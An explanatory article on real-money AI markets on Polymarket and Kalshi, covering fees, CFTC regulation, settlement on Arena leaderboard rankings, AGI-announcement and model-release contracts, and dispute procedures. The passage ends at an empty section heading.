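# Real-money AI markets on Polymarket and Kalshi: how they are built, settled and judged

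## How does a bet on AI work, what does it cost, and what law governs it?

Polymarket and Kalshi are prediction markets, exchanges where people trade contracts about future events. Polymarket opened in 2020 and Kalshi in 2021. Both cover artificial intelligence as well as sports, elections and the weather. Their AI questions include which company will have the top-ranked language model at the end of the month, when a company will release its next model, and whether OpenAI will announce that it has achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Journalists often quote the prices as forecasts.

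People on Polymarket and Kalshi trade event contracts, which pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. Suppose a trader pays 70 cents for a contract on Google having the top-ranked model on the last day of the month. If Google leads that day, the trader collects $1, a profit of 30 cents. If any other company leads, the trader loses the 70 cents. Someone else has taken the opposite side by paying 30 cents for a "No" contract, and the two stakes together make up the dollar that the winner receives. The exchange itself has no money at stake on the outcome. Either side can sell its contract to someone else while the market is open.

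The price can be read as a probability because traders push it toward the chance they assign to the outcome. If the true chance of a Google lead is q, the contract pays q dollars on average, so buying at 70 cents makes money in the long run only if q is above 0.70, and betting against Google makes money only if q is below that. Traders who think the chance is 80% therefore buy and push the price up, while those who think it is 60% bet against Google and push it down. This assumes that traders don't mind risk, have money to spare and have no better use for it in the meantime. A contract on AGI that runs for years ties up the stake for years, and for that reason alone its price can be lower than the probability traders assign.

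Traders' offers set the price on both exchanges. Each exchange keeps an order book, a list of standing offers to buy and sell with their prices and quantities, and matches every incoming order with the best offer on the other side. Suppose the best buyer in the Google market offers 67 cents, while one seller has 100 contracts at 70 cents and another has 400 at 73. The 3-cent gap between the best offers to buy and sell is the spread. Someone who buys at 70 cents and immediately sells gets 67 back. Someone who wants 300 contracts pays 70 cents each for the first 100 and 73 for the rest, an average of 72. This market has little liquidity, meaning that even a modest purchase moves the price. The implied probability is anywhere from 67 to 70%, and one order to buy 100 contracts would raise the upper figure to 73%.

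### What a trade costs

Fees depend on which party to the trade was there first. A maker posts an offer that waits in the book, and a taker accepts an offer already waiting. On its international exchange Polymarket charges only takers, by this formula:

fee = C × r × p × (1 − p)

Here C is the number of contracts, p the price in dollars and r a rate that varies by subject. For technology markets r is 0.05. It was 0.04 until 20 November 2026, when Polymarket raised it and cut the rate for economics and culture from 0.05 to 0.01, so AI bettors now pay the top rate, as do sports and election bettors. Polymarket pays part of the fees to makers as a reward for keeping offers in the book, and sets each maker's share by trading volume over the previous 30 days.

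Kalshi's formula has the same form, with a rate of 0.07. Kalshi filed that figure in 2022 with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal agency that regulates derivatives in the United States, and the data company Allium uses it to calculate fees in its records of Kalshi trades. Makers on Kalshi pay no fee by default. Some markets charge them one, but only if the waiting offer trades, according to Kalshi's *Fees* page. The maker rate is 0.0175, a quarter of the taker rate. It replaced a flat fee of a quarter of a cent per contract, which cost anyone trading one-cent contracts a quarter of their stake, as the trade news site InGame pointed out.

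Polymarket's separate US exchange charges fees differently. Under Polymarket US's undated *Trading Fee Schedule*, a taker pays 0.10% of the purchase price and the maker receives 0.10%. O'Boyle (2025), in *Polymarket Reveals Fees For Upcoming US Exchange, Undercutting Rival Kalshi*, gave the planned rate as 0.01%, so the rate has changed at least once and may change again.

| Exchange | Taker's fee | 100 contracts at 50¢ | 100 contracts at 97¢ | Maker |
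|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi | 0.07 × C × p × (1 − p) | $1.75 | $0.21 | Usually free |
| Polymarket, international (technology) | 0.05 × C × p × (1 − p) | $1.25 | $0.15 | Free, can earn a rebate |
| Polymarket US | 0.001 × C × p | $0.05 | $0.10 | Receives 0.10% |

Kalshi's fee at a price of 97 cents is 20.37 cents before rounding. Ordinary customers pay 21 cents because their balances move in whole cents. Balances for direct members of the exchange move in hundredths of a cent, according to Kalshi's *Fee Rounding* page. Kalshi also sets special fees for some markets, so a trader has to check the order screen for a given market's fee.

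The factor p × (1 − p) is the variance of a bet that pays $1 with probability p. It peaks at 50 cents, which is why both exchanges can advertise small fees on near-certain outcomes. But as a share of the buyer's possible gain, the fee rises with the price. The possible gain on a contract is 1 − p, so the share is r × p. On Polymarket's international exchange, that is 2.5% at 50 cents and 4.85% at 97 cents. On Kalshi, it is 3.5% and about 6.8%.

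Fees also make the price a less precise forecast. A Polymarket taker who buys at 50 cents profits on average only if the true probability is above 51.25%, and one who buys at 97 cents only if it is above 97.15%. In the imagined Google market, the fee at 70 cents is 1.05 cents a contract and half the spread is another 1.5 cents, so a taker gains nothing by correcting an error of a point or two. A maker can still profit from correcting it by posting a better offer and waiting. In a thinly traded AI market, the spread may well cost more than the fee.

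### Kalshi certifies its own contracts

Kalshi is a designated contract market, an exchange with a CFTC licence to list futures, options and swaps for the public. A federal court document of March 2026, reproduced in *2026 Membership Book FINAL* (2026), dates the licence to 2020. The licence covers the exchange and does not mean that the CFTC has approved each question on it.

Kalshi self-certifies new contracts, which means it declares to the CFTC that a contract complies with the law and then lists it. The Congressional Research Service, in *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets*, traces this procedure to the Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000, which ended the requirement for prior approval. An exchange can still ask the CFTC to approve a contract first.

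Two AI contracts show how little the public part of this process involves. The CFTC's record for the first, *Will OpenAI claim to have achieved AGI by date?* (2024), lists the date as 5 January 2024, the type as "Swap (Binary Option)" and the status as "Certified". That status records Kalshi's declaration, not a CFTC finding about OpenAI, AGI or the quality of the question.

The second contract concerned the gap between OpenAI's and Google's best models, in points on a public leaderboard. Kalshi filed it on Friday 1 November 2024 and planned to start trading on Monday the 4th. Kalshi's *CFTC Regulation 40.2(a) Notification Regarding the Initial Listing* (2024) gives only one sentence of public explanation for the contract's purpose, which is that it relates to "the competition between the two leading AI companies". The cover page puts it in the category "Political Decision". The rest of the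 filing covers mechanics, including a $1 payout, prices between 1 and 99 cents, and a limit of $25,000 per member at each point threshold. It also names LMSYS, the research group then behind the leaderboard, as the "Source Agency", which Kalshi (2024) defines in its rulebook as the agency that publishes the figure on which a contract settles.

Kalshi had to certify that the contract complies with the Commodity Exchange Act, which includes a core principle that exchanges list only contracts not readily susceptible to manipulation. A false certification would expose the exchange to action by its regulator. But Kalshi put its discussion of the core principles and its remarks on the source agency in separate confidential appendices, so outsiders can't see why it thought a leaderboard built from anonymous users' votes was hard enough to manipulate. The procedure also doesn't require a check of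 whether the leaderboard measures capability or whether traders will understand the wording.

Kalshi filed many more such contracts the same way. A list that Kalshi (2024) sent to the CFTC two weeks later includes templates for contracts on which organization will have the top-ranked language model on a given date, whether an organization will release a new model before a given date, whether a model will reach a given score, and whether Congress will pass a law limiting large language models. With a template, Kalshi can fill in new companies and dates without writing a new contract each time. The same filing replaced the fixed limits on holdings with "accountability levels", set at 25,000 contracts in nearly all cases. Kalshi may restrict a trader who exceeds the level but doesn't have to.

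### Polymarket's two exchanges

Polymarket, by contrast, started without a licence. In January 2022 the CFTC settled charges that Polymarket had offered event contracts to Americans without registering as an exchange. Its operating company, Blockratize, paid a $1.4 million penalty and agreed to wind down the markets that broke the rules. After that, the company reserved its main site for customers abroad.

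Polymarket returned to the United States by buying QCEX, a group that owned a clearing house and an exchange, QCX, newly licensed as a designated contract market. It announced the $112 million purchase in July 2025. QCX now does business as Polymarket US. Like Kalshi, it operates under the federal regime and can certify its own contracts.

Polymarket's two venues share a brand but have little in common legally. The international exchange at polymarket.com runs through a Panamanian company, Adventure One QSS, and settles trades in USDC, a cryptocurrency token pegged to the dollar. The CFTC does not license it. Anyone can view its prices, but it refuses orders from US residents, whom it directs to the US venue, and from people in some other countries, including France.

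Polymarket's well-known AI markets, including the monthly ones on the best model, trade on polymarket.com, its offshore exchange, where they fall under the technology fee. Its US venue opened with sports markets. The Polymarket odds that newspapers quote on the leading AI company therefore normally come from the offshore exchange, where Americans, including most employees of the leading American AI companies, are not supposed to trade. For US residents, Kalshi has been the more obvious licensed place to make such a bet.

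### Federal rules and state gambling laws

In 2010 Congress gave the CFTC the power to prohibit event contracts that involve terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or conduct illegal under state or federal law, if it finds them contrary to the public interest. The CFTC used this power in September 2023 against Kalshi's contracts on which party would control Congress, and a federal court in Washington ruled for Kalshi a year later. When the CFTC proposed to rewrite its rule on such contracts, the law firm Cahill (2026) gave clients a history of the rule that includes both decisions.

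The CFTC published that proposal, *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), on 12 June 2026 and took comments until 27 July. Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026) reported that the agency approved the final version on 4 December. The review now has two steps, according to CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets* (2026). The CFTC first decides whether a contract involves one of the listed activities. If it does, the agency weighs the contract's benefits, such as hedging, against its risks, such as manipulation and inside information. A review must begin within 10 days of listing and can last up to 90 days. The rule takes effect 60 days after its publication in the Federal Register, so not before February 2027.

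Most AI contracts should not get past the first step, because a model release or an announcement about AGI is none of the five things on the list. Leaderboard markets come closest, since betting on who finishes first in a ranking is a little like betting on a contest. Whether they are on the list depends largely on how broadly the CFTC interprets "gaming". Inside information is a concern in AI markets, but under this rule it counts against a contract only if the contract reaches the second step.

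The states raise a more basic objection, that these contracts are gambling and need a state licence. The case for federal control rests on the Commodity Exchange Act, which gives the CFTC exclusive jurisdiction over swaps traded on licensed exchanges. The Act's definition of a swap includes a payment that depends on an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence". Kalshi argues that a state cannot ban an event contract that fits this definition, just as it cannot ban wheat futures.

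State authorities answer that the outcome of a game is not that sort of event, and that Congress gave no sign of wanting to end state control of gambling when it legislated on financial derivatives after the 2008 crisis. Kalshi's opponents also rely on a CFTC rule, the old Regulation 40.11. In a court filing that appears in *2026 Membership Book FINAL*, they read it as a flat ban on contracts that involve gaming or anything unlawful under state law. Kalshi replied that a ban also requires a separate public-interest finding. The December rule adopts Kalshi's two-step structure, which weakens its opponents' argument for contracts listed from now on, but the rule can't settle what Congress meant by "swap".

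The CFTC has sided with Kalshi on that as well. In October 2026, it proposed rules stating that prediction markets fall under its "exclusive jurisdiction", beyond the reach of the states, according to Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority*. Tupikova's *CFTC Carves Licensed Sportsbooks Out of the Swap Definition* (2026) describes a companion rule, effective on publication, that excludes state-licensed sportsbooks from the definition of a swap. Without that exclusion, the federal argument would imply that ordinary bookmakers are breaking federal law, because every bet on an event would be a swap. Adding event contracts to the definition was still only a proposal when Tupikova wrote, and the courts will ultimately decide whether the statute allows it.

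This dispute is mostly about sports contracts, not AI ones. AI contracts also seem easier to defend, because the release of a major model moves share prices and corporate budgets, so its "commercial consequence" is much clearer than that of a basketball score. But a state that wins on the broad argument that event contracts are bets, and that states have the authority to regulate bets, would have grounds to go after AI markets too.

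The dispute has already involved traders' open positions. On 12 July 2026 Kalshi notified the CFTC of an emergency rule to force the liquidation of certain contracts involving Michigan residents. The CFTC blocked the rule in its *Order Staying Emergency Rule Filed by KalshiEX LLC* (2026) and told Kalshi to honour the open trades. Forced liquidation could close a trader's long-dated AGI contract years early, at whatever price the exchange set.

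Whatever the courts decide, from 29 January 2027 licensed exchanges must report event contracts under the regime for futures and collect data on who their traders are (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*). That could help the CFTC spot an AI company's employee betting on the company's own release date, if the bet is on Kalshi or Polymarket US. The rule depends on a licensing system that does not include polymarket.com, which has the best-known AI markets.

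## What do the monthly "best AI model" markets pay out on?

The monthly "best AI model" markets pay out on first place in Arena's public text leaderboard at a stated minute. Arena is a company that ranks language models by users' votes, and it says it has collected more than 82 million votes. It began as Chatbot Arena, a project of the LMSYS research group, and later became LMArena. The exchanges' rules still use the older names.

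### How votes become a ranking

A visitor to Arena types a request, reads two answers from unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to rank contestants from head-to-head results, as explained by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. Each model gets a strength β, and the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their strengths:

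P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B))

Arena estimates each model's strength by finding the scores that best fit all the votes together, so a win over a strong model counts for more than a win over a weak one. It then converts the scores to a chess-style scale, on which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a vote. Leads at the top are far smaller. On 24 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had 1,539 points and Gemini 4 Argon had 1,528, according to DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model* (2026). An 11-point lead means voters comparing the two should pick Carbon about 51.6% of the time.

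Voters tend to like long, neatly formatted answers, so Arena applies a correction called style control. Li and colleagues added terms to the formula for differences in length, headers, bold text and lists, so that a model isn't credited for the part of a win that comes from style. They measure a difference in length relative to the combined length of the two answers, so twenty extra tokens (word fragments) count for much more against a 20-token answer than against a 500-token one. Length mattered much more than the other features. With the correction, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the correction is imperfect, because whatever makes an answer better can also make it longer.

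Arena's default view has style control on, but both exchanges settle their main monthly markets with it off, so a trader who reads the default leaderboard is looking at the wrong table. Robinhood, a brokerage that resells such contracts, reminds customers to tick "Remove Style Control" on its contract page *Best AI this week*. Polymarket also runs markets with style control on, and the titles are easy to confuse. Its "best AI model" markets have it off, but a "top AI model" market has it on, according to Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?*, a copy of a Polymarket page.

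Each score also has a confidence interval, a range that allows for luck in which votes came in. Arena's older ranking, Rank (UB), where UB stands for upper bound, used these ranges:

Rank (UB) of model M = 1 + the number of models whose lower limit is above M's upper limit

Several models can share a place under this formula. Cherry AI's *Model Leaderboard* (2025) shows at least four in third place in June 2025, with scores of 1,428, 1,428, 1,424 and 1,422. None was clearly ahead because their ranges overlapped. The lowest-scoring model's range reached up to 1,426, while the ranges of the two highest-scoring models reached down to 1,425 and 1,424.

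LMArena announced a new ranking method on 14 November 2025. The Rank column now orders models by score, without ties. A separate "rank spread" gives the best and worst place each model might deserve, and the best place comes from the same formula as Rank (UB).

Kalshi's rules still refer to Rank (UB), but the model with the highest score wins. It always has a Rank (UB) of 1, because no other model's range can lie entirely above its own, and Kalshi's rules now break ties in favor of the higher score.

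### Kalshi pays on a model, Polymarket on a company

Kalshi's *TOPMODEL* sets out its terms, and Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* reproduces Polymarket's current rules for its year-end market. The monthly markets for December 2026 use the same times and tie-breaks.

| | Kalshi | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
| Each contract names | One model | One company |
| Time of the check | 10 a.m. Eastern time | Noon Eastern time |
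| Ranking | Rank (UB), style control off | Rank, style control off |
| First tie-break | Higher score | Higher score, unrounded |
| Further tie-breaks | More votes, then earlier release | Alphabetical order of companies |
| If the leaderboard is offline | Kalshi can set payouts under its rulebook | The market waits for it to return |

Polymarket's December rules also exclude models marked "AutoEval". Arena introduced AutoEval scores on 30 July 2026, according to its *Product Changelog* (2026). They are a machine's estimate of how users would vote, for models that don't have enough real votes yet.

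The two exchanges agreed on the winner's maker for almost a year, and then began to diverge. These are the results that DeFi Rate collected from both:

| Month | Kalshi's winning model | Polymarket's winning company |
|---|---|---|
| August–October 2025 | gemini-2.5-pro | Google |
| November 2025–January 2026 | gemini-3-pro | Google |
| February 2026 | claude-opus-4-6 | Anthropic |
| March–June 2026 | claude-opus-4-6-thinking | Anthropic |
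| July 2026 | None of those listed | Anthropic |
| August 2026 | claude-opus-5-max | Anthropic |
| September 2026 | None of those listed | Anthropic |
| October 2026 | None of those listed | Google |

In October 2026 Kalshi had contracts on three models and all three settled at No, so everyone who bought Yes lost. On Polymarket, everyone who bought Google won. The results probably differed because the winning model arrived late. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) has no entry for Gemini 4 Carbon up to 26 October, but LLM Reference shows it in first place on the style-controlled board of 28 October. A Kalshi contract written early in the month is unlikely to have named it, while Polymarket's Google contract covered it automatically.

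July and September fit the same pattern. Arena added Claude Opus 5 to the text board on 27 July and Claude Opus 5.5 on 25 September. Anthropic won on Polymarket in both months, while every Kalshi contract lost. By the end of August, Claude Opus 5 had been on the board for a month, and Kalshi's contract on one version of it paid out.

The prices of Kalshi's listed models don't have to add up to 100%, because a model without a contract could win. For the same reason, the combined price of the listed Claude models doesn't give the odds for Anthropic. Kalshi also treats different settings of one model as separate outcomes. The "thinking" version that won from March to June is Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning switched on, and traders who held contracts on the plain version lost.

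The two markets can also settle differently because their checks are two hours apart. Suppose that at 10 a.m. on 31 December, Carbon leads Claude Opus 5.5 by 1,540 points to 1,538, so Kalshi's Carbon contract wins. At 11 a.m., Arena adds a batch of new votes that raises Claude to 1,541, and at noon Anthropic wins on Polymarket. A trader who had paid 30 cents for Claude Opus 5.5 on Kalshi and 65 cents for Google on Polymarket, expecting one of them to pay $1, loses both bets and the full 95 cents.

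### How the rules on ties changed

Kalshi's older *TOPAI* contract named an organization and paid if that organization had the top-ranked model on any day before a given date. Kalshi checked the leaderboard every morning at 10, and a tie for first place did not count. Read literally, this rule would exclude even a tie between two models from the same company.

The contract in Robinhood's *Best AI at the end of 2025* was harsher, because it covered only 31 December and settled every outcome at No if two models tied under Rank (UB). Someone who paid 88 cents for Gemini therefore needed Google to lead by more than the margin of error. Under the same rule, no Yes buyer would have collected in October 2026. Carbon's range reached down to 1,518, and Argon had 1,520 points in HelloGitHub's *October 2026 LM Ranking* (2026), so Google's own two models would have tied. In July 2025, Arena had changed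 how it weights votes, which widened the confidence intervals, and it told users to expect more ties.

The tie-breaks in TOPMODEL solve this problem because the board now always has exactly one winner, whether or not Kalshi has listed it. An April 2025 amendment, which didn't apply to the year-end contract, may have introduced the tie-breaks, but Robinhood's page mentions the amendment without describing it.

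Polymarket's markets originally paid out based on score. The October 2025 market, copied in Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of October?*, went to the company with the highest score and used alphabetical order to settle ties. The market for 24 April 2026, shown in Polymarket Explorer's *Will any other model be the top AI model on April 24*, still used the score, but the market for 1 May used rank, according to Orrery's *Will any other model be the best AI model on May 1*.

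Since the Rank column only sorts models by score, that switch should almost never change the winner. The change to the tie-break is more useful. The May 2026 rules, as copied by Polymarket Explorer, break ties by the "underlying, unrounded" scores first, then by alphabetical order. This removes an ambiguity in the older wording, which left it unclear whether two models that both showed 1,504 were tied. If they were, Anthropic would have won any tie with Google, OpenAI or xAI because its name comes first alphabetically. The rules give no reason for the change.

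Polymarket also has contracts on whether a company will reach first place at any time before the end of 2026. Polymarket Explorer shows that a tie for first is enough to win these contracts, the reverse of Kalshi's old TOPAI rule.

### Is the top-ranked model the best one?

Carbon led on 24 November despite strong competition. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had both joined the text board five days earlier, according to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026). Those two models were roughly tied at the top of that month's Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, as Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026).

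Epoch's index depends mostly on whether models get hard tasks right, while Arena's ranking depends on which answers people like better when they ask their own questions. A trader could therefore be right that Fable 5.2 is the most capable model available and still lose money betting on Anthropic.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) makes the main published case against the leaderboard. It found that a few companies privately tested many versions of a model on Arena, 27 in one case, and published only the best result. Because scores are partly luck, the highest score among 27 equally good versions will be too high.

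In its response, Arena wrote that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test as many versions as the system had room for. Arena said the paper's figure of more than 100 points for the possible advantage came from a simulation with an arbitrary amount of noise. It estimated the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes come in. Arena also disputed the claim that access to its data could improve performance by 112%. That experiment used a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge, not Arena's human voters.

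Arena's objection to the simulation seems fair, but Arena did not deny the private testing. A difference of 11 points is enough to decide a Kalshi contract, and Carbon led Argon by that much on 24 November. The advantage is largest while a model is new, and new models seem to have decided several recent monthly markets.

Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that was tuned to appeal to voters. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, Arena said Meta should have made this clearer and promised stricter policies. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) now requires a developer that wants an early listing to confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the model if the two differ.

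In September 2025, after the criticism, Arena also began to filter out users with anomalous voting patterns and to mark a score as "preliminary" if the model was tested anonymously before release. The mark stays until the model has "enough" new votes, though Arena had proposed a specific threshold of 2,000 in its response to the criticism. Developers can still test several versions privately. Neither Kalshi's TOPMODEL terms nor Polymarket's year-end rules exclude preliminary scores, so a model can win a market on a score that Arena still warns may change.

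Private testing also gives some people an advantage in the market, because Arena shares the results with the developer before the public sees them. The rules on Robinhood's contract page bar trading by employees of the organization that runs the leaderboard and by anyone with material non-public information.

The best argument for settling these markets on the leaderboard is that anyone can look at the table at noon and see who is first. When the exchanges split in October, neither had to judge which company's AI was really better. A contract on "the most capable model" would need someone to make that judgement. Arena has also published its ranking code and some of its votes, so outsiders can partly check its work. But Arena can change how it produces the scores while a contract is open. On 12 May 2026 it began counting votes from a new source and warned that scores might shift slightly.

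Kalshi's *CODINGMODEL* pays on the company whose model has the highest coding average on LiveBench, a benchmark that marks answers automatically instead of asking users which they prefer. If companies tie for first, the dollar is split equally among them, rounded down to a whole cent. In a three-way tie, Yes on each of the three pays 33 cents and No pays 67. An answer's charm doesn't affect its LiveBench score, but the contract covers only coding, so its result doesn't show which model is best overall either.

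## Who decides whether a model was released or AGI announced?

Unlike leaderboard markets, which settle on a public table, contracts on model releases and AGI announcements require someone to interpret what a company has done or said. Kalshi's own staff do this for its contracts. On Polymarket's international exchange, anyone can challenge a proposed outcome, and after two challenges the holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA vote to decide the outcome.

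### The AGI contracts pay on an announcement

Polymarket's contract for 2026 pays Yes if OpenAI or "an official representative of the company" announces by 31 December that it has created AGI. ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2026) reproduces the rules. OpenAI's own statements are the main evidence, but "a consensus of credible reporting" also counts. The rules don't define AGI or specify which evidence takes priority if OpenAI and the press disagree. ClearMarket, which grades market rules for clarity, gave them a C, partly because of that gap. Polymarket had used the same wording for its 2025 contract, on which people traded $358,000, according to the data site Struct.

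Kalshi's contract on OpenAI is just as brief. It pays if OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI, and OpenAI is the only source, according to *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* from Solflare, a cryptocurrency wallet that offers Kalshi's contracts. Kalshi's contract on whether any company will achieve AGI is much more precise. According to Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*, the company must explicitly state that it has "achieved, attained, reached, or developed" AGI. Calling a system "AGI-like", "AGI-level" or "near-AGI" isn't enough.

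None of these contracts requires a system to meet any definition of AGI, including the one in OpenAI's charter: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Yes buyers would lose if OpenAI built such a system but called it something else, and they could win if a company declared AGI to promote a mediocre product. Kalshi's any-company contract is especially vulnerable to such a declaration because it accepts an official announcement from any public company, or from any private one that at least two of the listed news outlets have covered.

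OpenAI came close to announcing AGI on 3 September 2026, when it launched GPT-6 Astra. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" and closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". A reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. According to Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026), Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, referring to an earlier agreement with Microsoft, and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that when asked whether Astra could herald AGI, Brockman answered, "I think it might be about this model".

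Under Kalshi's any-company wording, this shouldn't count, because Brockman talked about an era and never stated that OpenAI had achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI. Polymarket's wording is more open to argument, because the president of OpenAI is plainly an official representative and journalists disagreed about what Brockman had claimed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, took it as a declaration. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, wrote that Astra "likely marks the onset" of AGI by OpenAI's account, and the page title of Fried (2026), *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, states that the model "may represent AGI". "No" still looks like the better reading, because a reporter invited Brockman to make the announcement and Brockman didn't.

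A market is much easier to settle when the company flatly denies the claim. In January 2025, after viral posts on X claimed that OpenAI had secretly achieved AGI, chief executive Sam Altman wrote that the company had not built it (Fortune, 2025).

Brockman's comment about the Microsoft agreement also matters to anyone holding these contracts. If declaring AGI no longer has contractual consequences, OpenAI has one less reason to be careful with the word, which Siegler argues has become a marketing term. An announcement could therefore become more likely without any change in the technology.

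### What counts as a release

Under the terms in Kalshi's *MODELRELEASE*, a release contract pays if the company releases the named model "to the public" after the contract opens and before a given date. A closed beta doesn't count, but a release to only some paid members does. Kalshi uses that company as the source for settling the contract.

Polymarket defines a release slightly differently. Under its rules for a market on Anthropic's next model, which Struct reproduces, an open beta or a waitlist that anyone can join counts as a release, but private access does not.

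The two wordings could give different results for the Astra launch. OpenAI first gave the model to a limited number of organizations and said that paying ChatGPT users and developers would get it soon, according to International Business Times. If Polymarket's OpenAI markets use the same wording as its Anthropic ones, Astra would not have counted as released that day. On Kalshi, a Yes holder could argue that organizations with paid accounts are "only some paid members", while a No holder could call the same arrangement a closed beta. That dispute would decide a contract whose deadline fell between the first access and the wider rollout.

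Product names can also make an outcome unclear. Polymarket had a market on the release of "Claude 5", which it defined as a product explicitly named Claude 5 or one recognized as the successor to Claude 4, according to Struct. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Yes holders could cite the 5 in both names, while No holders could argue that neither product is called Claude 5 and that both belong to a new line. A separate market on a "Claude Mythos model" by 9 June did not have this ambiguity and stood at 100% Yes after $1.21 million of trading.

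Three days after the release, Anthropic suspended access to both models to comply with US export controls, then restored it on 1 July, according to Willison (2026). A release contract pays on the release, so the suspension shouldn't have reversed a Yes resolution. Polymarket opened a separate market on when US customers would regain access to Fable 5. Its rules, also copied on Struct, list both names and accept any model that Anthropic or credible reporting confirms to be the same one. This is a sensible way to handle a renamed model, and it would have improved the "Claude 5" rules.

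No dispute over an AI market seems to have a detailed public record. The wording in the Astra and Claude 5 cases could lead to a dispute, but the cases don't show how anyone would rule on it. Sports, politics and cryptocurrency account for more than two thirds of disputed Polymarket events, according to *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026).

### How Polymarket reaches a ruling

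Polymarket's international exchange settles these markets through UMA's "optimistic oracle", so called because it assumes a proposed outcome is right unless someone objects. Suppose someone had proposed after Brockman's briefing that the AGI market settle at Yes. Under Polymarket's published procedure, this is what would have happened:

1. The proposer puts up a bond, typically $750, and loses it if the proposal turns out to be wrong or too early.
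2. Anyone who disagrees has two hours to challenge the proposal by putting up the same amount. If nobody does, Yes stands and its holders collect.
3. After a first challenge, the process starts again with a new proposal.
4. If someone challenges the new proposal as well, the question goes to UMA's token holders. They get 24 to 48 hours to debate the evidence on Discord, a chat service, and about 48 hours to vote.

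Under Polymarket's general instructions, anyone can propose an outcome, but ClearMarket lists the AGI market as one where only approved proposers can. A disputed market takes four to six days to settle.

UMA holders vote in secret and reveal their votes afterwards, so they can't simply copy each other. UMA weights each vote by the tokens behind it and takes tokens from people who vote against the majority (Shepstone, 2026, *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)*). In theory, voters who can't coordinate will all expect the others to vote for the truth, which makes the truth the safest vote. But the penalty depends only on disagreeing with the majority, so if most voters expect a wrong answer to win and vote for it, an honest voter loses tokens.

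Before the vote, Polymarket can also publish "additional context" on how to read the rules, although this must not change the question's basic intent. UMA voters are supposed to take this context into account, and Shepstone cites an analysis finding that they have never overruled it. Polymarket therefore has considerable influence over a process it describes as decentralized.

Polymarket issued one such clarification in a market on whether Strategy, a company that holds large amounts of bitcoin, would sell any by 31 May 2026. The market had more than $60 million in trading. Strategy sold 32 bitcoins in the last days of May but disclosed the sale only on 1 June. The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026) reported that Polymarket told voters that confirmation after the deadline did not qualify. The same question would arise if an AI company quietly switched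 on a model late at night, just before a market's deadline, and announced it the next morning.

Polymarket US doesn't use UMA. Its own markets team decides outcomes, according to Shepstone, so contracts with the same wording could settle differently on Polymarket's two exchanges.

### How Kalshi reaches a ruling

Kalshi's staff check the outcome against the source named in the contract. That takes from one hour to more than twelve, depending mostly on when the source provides the information, according to Kalshi's *Market Outcomes*.

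If a contract's outcome is in doubt, Kalshi can refer it to its Outcome Review Committee before paying anyone. Under Kalshi's January 2025 rulebook, parts of which it has since amended, the committee has 24 hours to decide and its decision is final. If nobody can determine the outcome, Kalshi can pay both sides according to the last traded price. If Kalshi thinks that price is unfair, the committee decides how to split the $1 payout. Kalshi can also replace a contract's source if the original becomes unavailable or changes significantly.

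According to Shepstone, traders can ask Kalshi to settle a market, but they can't force a review and have no independent body to appeal to. In January 2026 Kalshi wrongly graded several contracts on how many games American football teams would win. It paid the winners in full after a journalist's coverage drew more than a million views. The Massachusetts attorney general has complained that Kalshi "writes the rules for the contract" and determines how it settles. In Kalshi's defence, it files its contract terms with the CFTC, and the exchange itself has no money on either outcome.

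The two exchanges' methods produced different results after the Super Bowl in February 2026. Both had contracts on whether the rapper Cardi B would perform at halftime. She danced on stage and appeared to mouth the lyrics, but had no microphone. According to the law firm Steptoe, Kalshi's rules excluded dancing without singing or playing an instrument. Kalshi decided the outcome was ambiguous and paid 26 cents for Yes and 74 cents for No, based on the last price before it paused trading. Polymarket's contract settled at Yes despite a challenge. *Prop bet chaos as Kalshi calls Cardi B’s Super Bowl cameo* (Cohen, 2026) reports that one Kalshi trader who held Yes filed a complaint with the CFTC asking for $3,700.

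Kalshi could have done the same with an AGI contract if it had found Brockman's remarks ambiguous, paying traders according to their own guesses about the ruling. Someone who had bought Yes at 10 cents before the price jumped to 40 during the confusion would have made money without OpenAI announcing anything.

### Do UMA voters judge their own bets?

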